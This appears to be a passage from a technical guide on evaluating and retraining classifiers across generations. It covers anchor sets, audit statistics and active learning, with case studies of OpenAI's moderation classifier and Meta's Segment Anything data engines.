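1. Before looking at any results, write down how large a gain would justify the change and which categories must not get worse.
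2. Set both thresholds on separate data, for example so that both classifiers flag the same number of items.
3. Run both on the anchor set and compare them category by category.
4. Run both on a large pool of new items. Have people label a random sample of the disagreements, without telling them which classifier gave which verdict.
5. Have people label a random sample of the items on which the classifiers agree, including items that both reject.
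6. Promote the new classifier only if it meets the conditions from step 1. Otherwise keep the old one.

### Building the anchor set

The core of an anchor set should be a random sample of the data the classifier will work on. Rare groups need extra items, but each group should be weighted by its real share of the data so that the extra items don't distort the overall result. Suppose a developer starts with a random sample of 1,000 items and adds 500 from a group that makes up 2% of the data, and the classifier is wrong on 20% of the group and 5% of everything else. Counting all 1,500 items equally gives an error of 10.2%. Weighting by real share gives 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 5% = 5.3%.

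As with training labels, the extra items can come from those that a classifier flags. This is fair to a later classifier if every item, flagged or not, had a known, nonzero chance of selection and the weights reflect those chances. For a universal classifier, the anchor set also needs many descriptions, including some that never appear in training. Two thousand items for each of five descriptions would give precise results for those five but poor evidence about any others.

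Near copies of anchor items, such as another page from the same template, also have to stay out of training. If someone studies the errors on an anchor item to fix them, it is safest to move that item to the training data and draw a new one.

When the data change, the developer should draw a new random sample but keep the old set and test every generation on both. If accuracy is still 92% on the old set but only 85% on the new one, the new data are probably harder. With only the new set, it would look as if the classifier had got worse.

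A small trusted set can also help choose the first teacher. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes how the team behind Apertus, an open Swiss language model, filtered its fine-tuning instructions. Volunteers labelled a representative subset, and the team tested several candidate classifiers against those labels. The team chose a classifier based on Qwen3-32B and used it to label the complete dataset. The volunteers' web application ran on the same system that held the data, so labelling, testing and training could run in parallel without anyone copying the dataset elsewhere.

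### What a clean audit leaves open

Suppose a classifier rejects 10 million items, and a person checks 300 of them at random and finds no mistakes. If a share p of the rejections were wrong, the probability of this result would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when p is about 1%. So at 95% confidence, the error rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100,000 wrongly rejected items. In general, finding zero mistakes among n items gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the error rate.

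That limit is very loose for a rare category. The example classifier, with 90% recall and a 1% base rate, would correctly flag about 96,000 members for every 10 million items it rejected. If it had missed 100,000 members, its recall would be only 49%. It actually misses about 10,600, and a random check of 300 rejections would find at least one of them only about a quarter of the time.

Checking the rejected items with the highest scores finds more mistakes but still leaves the total number of misses uncertain. Suppose the developer checks 300 of the 500,000 highest-scoring rejections and finds 12 members, which suggests about 20,000 misses in that group. If a check of 300 of the other 9.5 million finds none, there could still be up to 95,000 more among them.

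### Comparing two generations

For a yes-or-no category, exactly one of two classifiers is right whenever they disagree. Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen disagreements, and the new classifier is right on 120 and the old one on 80. Then

z = (120 − 80) / √(120 + 80) ≈ 2.8

If the classifiers were equally good, a gap this large in either direction would arise only about 0.5% of the time. This probability comes from McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two classifiers on the same items.

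Labelling only the disagreements saves a lot of work. If the classifiers disagree on 4% of items, a developer would need to label about 5,000 random items to include 200 disagreements. The other 4,800 would not help decide between the two, because both classifiers are right on them or both are wrong. The overall gain in accuracy is the disagreement rate multiplied by the difference between the classifiers' accuracies on the disagreements. Here it is 4% × (60% − 40%) = 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 0.3 to 1.3.

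A higher total can hide a loss of recall, so it is worth splitting the disagreements by direction. The same 120 to 80 result could look like this:

| Change in verdict | New classifier right | Old classifier right |
|---|---|---|
| From "yes" to "no" | 105 | 45 |
| From "no" to "yes" | 15 | 35 |

The new classifier misses 45 members of the category that the old one caught, and catches 15 new ones. It is more accurate overall because it removed far more false positives than it added. That could be an improvement for collecting mathematics pages, but it would be a step backward for a filter meant to remove instructions for making weapons.

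Testing more students also raises the chance that one looks better by luck. If a developer tests 20 students on independent samples, and all of them are only as good as the old classifier, there is a 37% chance that at least one reaches a z of 2. Choosing the best student on one part of the trusted labels and testing it on another helps, for the same reason as when choosing a label threshold.

Some developers instead check whether a new classifier mostly agrees with the previous one. This can catch a broken training run, but it doesn't measure accuracy. If the old classifier is 90% accurate and the new one agrees with it on 96% of items, the new one could be from 86% to 94% accurate, depending on which is right when they differ. A perfect successor would agree with the old classifier on 90% of items, so a rule requiring 95% agreement would reject it.

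The disagreement test also misses any error that both generations share, such as labelling every football table as mathematics. The new classifier could be right on all 200 disagreements and still make this mistake, so step 5 also samples items on which the two generations agree.

### Which items to label next

Active learning means using the current model to choose which items people label for training. It also applies to tasks other than yes-or-no labelling. *BALD-SAM* (2026), for example, uses disagreement to decide where a person should next guide a model that outlines objects in images.

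Money for human labels is often better spent on items where two generations, or two different models, disagree than on items with scores near 0.5, since at least one classifier is wrong on each disagreement. Items near 0.5 can still be worth labelling, because the classifier has learned least about them. But many are uncertain because the definition is vague, and it is then better to improve the definition before buying more labels.

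Neither method will find a mistake that every model makes with confidence. To find those, people have to label random samples of the items that the models classified confidently. Most will turn out to be correct, but one mistake can reveal a whole group. If a checker finds a football table among the pages confidently classified as mathematics, the next step is to label a hundred more pages with tables to see how common the mistake is.

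Items chosen for labelling because the classifier was uncertain about them are harder than average, so the developer can't use them directly to estimate the classifier's accuracy. The developer therefore has to record why each item was chosen.

### OpenAI's moderation pipeline

OpenAI combined these methods in a moderation classifier it developed in 2022. The model is old, but *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports unusually detailed results. The classifier covered eight categories, some very rare. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats.

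In each round, the latest model scored a large random sample of real traffic. People then labelled a mix of items picked at random, items picked from those that scored above a threshold for some category, and items with scores closest to 0.5. The team changed the mix as the data and its own priorities changed.

To test this, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds. In each round, the model scored 500,000 items from OpenAI's traffic, and people labelled about 2,000 of them. The table shows how many of the chosen items belonged to each category.

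| Category | Random sampling | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| Any undesired content | 3.4% | About 40% |

Labelling 2,000 samples would turn up about two examples of self-harm with random sampling and about 37 with active learning. Active learning also improved the classifier more than random sampling did in every category, and up to ten times as much in rare ones. The experiment tested the three methods together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

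Labels from real traffic helped the classifier much more than substitutes did. When trained only on public data, the classifier scored 0.06 on self-harm, measured by the area under its precision-recall curve (1 is perfect). Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised the score to 0.09, and adding 60,000 labelled items from real traffic raised it to 0.62. The team also generated twice as many examples as its labelled training set contained and labelled each one by what its prompt had asked for. Adding these noisy examples made the classifier worse, so weak labels can do harm once a developer has plenty of good ones, even if they helped at the start.

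The human labels also needed checking. Random audits made the labellers look very accurate because nearly all the items were harmless. For each category, the auditors instead checked ten items that people had labelled as undesired and ten that the model had scored above 50%, then calculated the labellers' F1 score. Twenty items are enough to show that someone has misunderstood a category, but too few for a precise comparison.

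Markov and colleagues also looked for wrong labels in the training data. They split the data in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model score the other half. They flagged every item where the model disagreed with the existing label. Auditors checked a random sample of the flagged items, and if more than 30% of those labels were wrong, people relabelled all the flagged items. This method finds isolated mistakes well but can miss systematic errors in both halves.

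The team also found some of those errors by removing words from an example for as long as the classifier's score stayed above 0.8, which showed what the verdict depended on. On average, this cut an example from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments were really unsafe. One of the mistakes was the harmless phrase "all immigrants", which the classifier could treat as hateful because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful. A fragment like this gives people a whole group of items to check.

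### The Segment Anything data engines

Meta's Segment Anything models are probably the best-documented case of people and models improving a dataset together over many rounds. The models outline objects in images by producing masks, each of which marks all the pixels that belong to one object. Meta uses each model to collect data for the next one, a process it calls a data engine.

| Model and stage | What people did | Labels collected | Times retrained |
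|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, assisted | Clicked on objects and corrected the masks | 4.3 million masks | 6 |
| SAM, semi-automatic | Added objects that the model had not marked | 5.9 million masks | 5 |
| SAM, automatic | Audited a sample | 1.1 billion masks | Not applicable |
| SAM 2, phase 1 | Outlined an object in every video frame | 16,000 tracked objects | Not applicable |
| SAM 2, phase 2 | Outlined the first frame and redrew bad masks | 63,500 tracked objects | 2 |
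| SAM 2, phase 3 | Corrected the tracking with a few clicks | 197,000 tracked objects | 5 |
| SAM 3, phase 1 | Checked and corrected all proposals | 4.3 million image-phrase pairs | First version trained |
| SAM 3, phase 2 | Shared the checking with AI and corrected failures | 122 million pairs | 6 |
| SAM 3, phase 3 | Mainly corrected failures | 19.5 million pairs | 7 |
| SAM 3, phase 4 | Checked and corrected difficult videos | 467,000 tracked objects | Not reported |

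*Segment Anything* (2023) started with a model trained on public datasets and retrained it on the new masks people made. As it did so, labelling time fell from 34 to 14 seconds per mask. In the next, semi-automatic stage, the model filled in the masks it was confident about and people added the rest. Labelling time rose back to 34 seconds per mask because the easy objects were already done. A rise in labelling time can therefore mean that people are working on more useful items.

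In the automatic stage, the model received a grid of 1,024 points on each of 11 million images and proposed masks for whatever lay under each point. It kept only masks it was confident about and that hardly changed when the cutoff for including a pixel moved slightly. Professional annotators then corrected all of the roughly 50,000 masks in 500 random images. For 94% of the masks, the original and corrected versions overlapped by more than 90%, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Earlier studies had found an overlap of 85–91% between different people's masks. The audit may somewhat overstate the masks' quality, because the annotators started from the model's masks and may have left small errors alone. It also didn't measure how many objects the model had missed.

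*SAM 2* (2024) extended the process to video. At first, people labelled each frame separately with the original model, which took 37.8 seconds per frame. A first version of SAM 2 then carried a mask from one frame to the next, which cut the time to 7.4 seconds, and the full version cut it to 4.5. Other people checked each tracked object and sent bad ones back for correction. They also checked objects that the model had tracked without help, which supplied 451,700 of the final 642,600 tracked objects. The team learned from the failures where the model was weak.

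The faster method was worse on small objects. In a controlled comparison, 89% of the masks from phase 3 overlapped by more than 75% with the careful masks from phase 1. The figure was 100% for large objects and 73% for small ones.

The SAM 2 team also measured what each batch of data added, keeping the amount of training fixed.

| Training data | Score on own validation videos | Average on nine other benchmarks |
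|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets | 50.0 | 62.5 |
| Phase 1 added | 53.0 | 66.9 |
| Phase 2 added | 58.8 | 70.9 |
| Phase 3 added | 62.5 | 71.2 |
| Automatic tracking added | 63.2 | 71.5 |

Phase 3 still added 3.7 points on the team's own videos, but only 0.3 on the other benchmarks. A developer who tested only on data like the training data would have greatly overestimated the value of continuing.

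The validation videos are a good example of an anchor set. People labelled them with the slow method from phase 1, without SAM 2, so that the labels would not favour its mistakes. The team also split the videos by author and location so that similar objects would not appear in both the training and test sets.

### Letting AI check the labels in SAM 3

SAM 3 is the closest of these models to a universal classifier. It takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and marks every matching object in an image, or none if the phrase doesn't apply. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, divided the human work so that one person decided whether each proposed mask was good, another decided whether any matching objects were missing, and a third fixed the failures.

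In the second phase, they trained Llama 3.2 on verdicts from the first phase to do both checks. They compared the AI checkers with people on items that several people had reviewed, treating one person's verdict as the human prediction and the majority verdict of the others as the correct answer. The AI checkers were 77.7% accurate on mask quality, compared with 75% for people, and 81.1% accurate on missing objects, compared with 81.8% for people. For new kinds of images, the mask checker usually needed no further labels, while the checker for missing objects needed a few thousand.

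Carion and colleagues timed four ways of labelling the same food images. The average times reflect the final training data, in which 88.5% of the phrases did not apply to the image.

| Method | Phrase applies | Phrase doesn't apply | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People start from scratch | 236 seconds | 71 seconds | 90 seconds |
| People correct the model's masks | 205 | 70 | 86 |
| People check first, then correct failures | 207 | 30 | 50 |
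| AI checks, people correct failures | 152 | 6 | 23 |

Giving people the model's masks to correct saved almost no time. The large savings came from separating checking from correction and then automating the checks, mostly because this made it much quicker to confirm that a phrase did not apply. A text classifier might benefit less, since checking a yes-or-no label takes about as long as giving one. But an AI checker could still check the easy items and leave the rest to people.

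Phrases that did not apply to an image were very useful for training if the model wrongly found a match for them. For an image of a Siamese cat, for example, the pipeline might propose "tabby cat" and keep the phrase only if the current model found one. In a smaller experiment, adding 30 of these phrases per image raised the main score from 28.3 to 43.0. The score combines how well the model recognises whether a phrase applies with how accurately it outlines the objects.

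A comparison of training data also shows the value of human work. A model trained on existing datasets scored 23.7. Adding 45% of a fully AI-labelled dataset of 1.7 billion pairs raised the score to 32.8. Adding data from the pipeline with human correction instead raised it to 45.5, and adding both raised it to 47.4. The human-corrected data also covered more kinds of images, so better labels may not explain the whole difference.

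The full model scored 21.4 after phase 2, 54.4 after phase 3 and 54.5 after the video phase. Phase 3 also added the AI-labelled data and existing datasets, so the large jump doesn't measure the value of its human labels alone.

A test on food and drink images gives the best evidence that AI checks can sometimes replace people. Carion and colleagues removed these images from the training data of both SAM 3 and its checkers, then trained on three new sets of labels. Unchecked labels from the model helped a little. AI-checked labels were slightly less useful than labels that people had checked and corrected, but caught up as the data grew. The student eventually did better than the combined model and checkers that had labelled its data.

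This worked only when half of the training data was high-quality labels for other subjects. Without them, the AI-checked labels were clearly worse than the human ones. The checkers had also learned from around 10 million human-labelled examples. The new subject needed no human labels because people had already labelled so much data for other subjects.

If AI checkers decide which items reach people, any bad label they accept stays in the data. An independent test set is the best protection. For SAM 3's test set, three people labelled each image-phrase pair without seeing the model's output. People scored 55.5 against one other person chosen at random, but 76.2 against whichever other answer matched best. Many phrases have several reasonable readings, so a test set with one answer per item would have counted many good answers as mistakes.

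Meta has since used a similar combination of people and models to label three-dimensional shape, texture and position (Malik et al., 2025, *SAM 3D*). SAM 3.1, a later update to SAM 3, tracks all the objects in a video together instead of one at a time, mainly to run faster.

### Records to keep and when to stop

To undo a bad generation, a developer needs:

- all the raw items, including rejected ones
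- every version of each category's definition
- the source of each label, with its score, threshold and the version of the definition
- each generation's weights, starting model and list of training items
- the reason people labelled each item and its chance of selection
- every version of the anchor set, with a note of each decision made using it
- the counts behind every audit, since "no errors" could mean none in 30 or none in 3,000.

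With these records, a few rules cover most situations. The developer should set the exact limits before the first test, based on how much harm mistakes would do.

| What the developer finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The new generation doesn't clearly win the disagreement test | Keep the old one |
| Two generations in a row bring no clear gain | Stop, and spend the money on a better teacher or more human labels |
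| Overall accuracy rises, but a protected category gets worse | Don't promote, or keep the old classifier for that category |
| An audit of new data shows that the promoted classifier is worse than its predecessor | Roll back |
| The share of "yes" labels moves away from the share in the anchor set | Pause and check a sample before training again |
| Errors cluster on one kind of item | Clarify the definition, have people label similar items, and relabel that group |
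| The definition changes, or an early teacher turns out to have a systematic error | Relabel the raw data and retrain every generation that used the affected labels |

Rolling back a bad generation means restoring the old labels as well as the old model. Otherwise, if the bad model has already relabelled the pool, the next generation will train on its mistakes.
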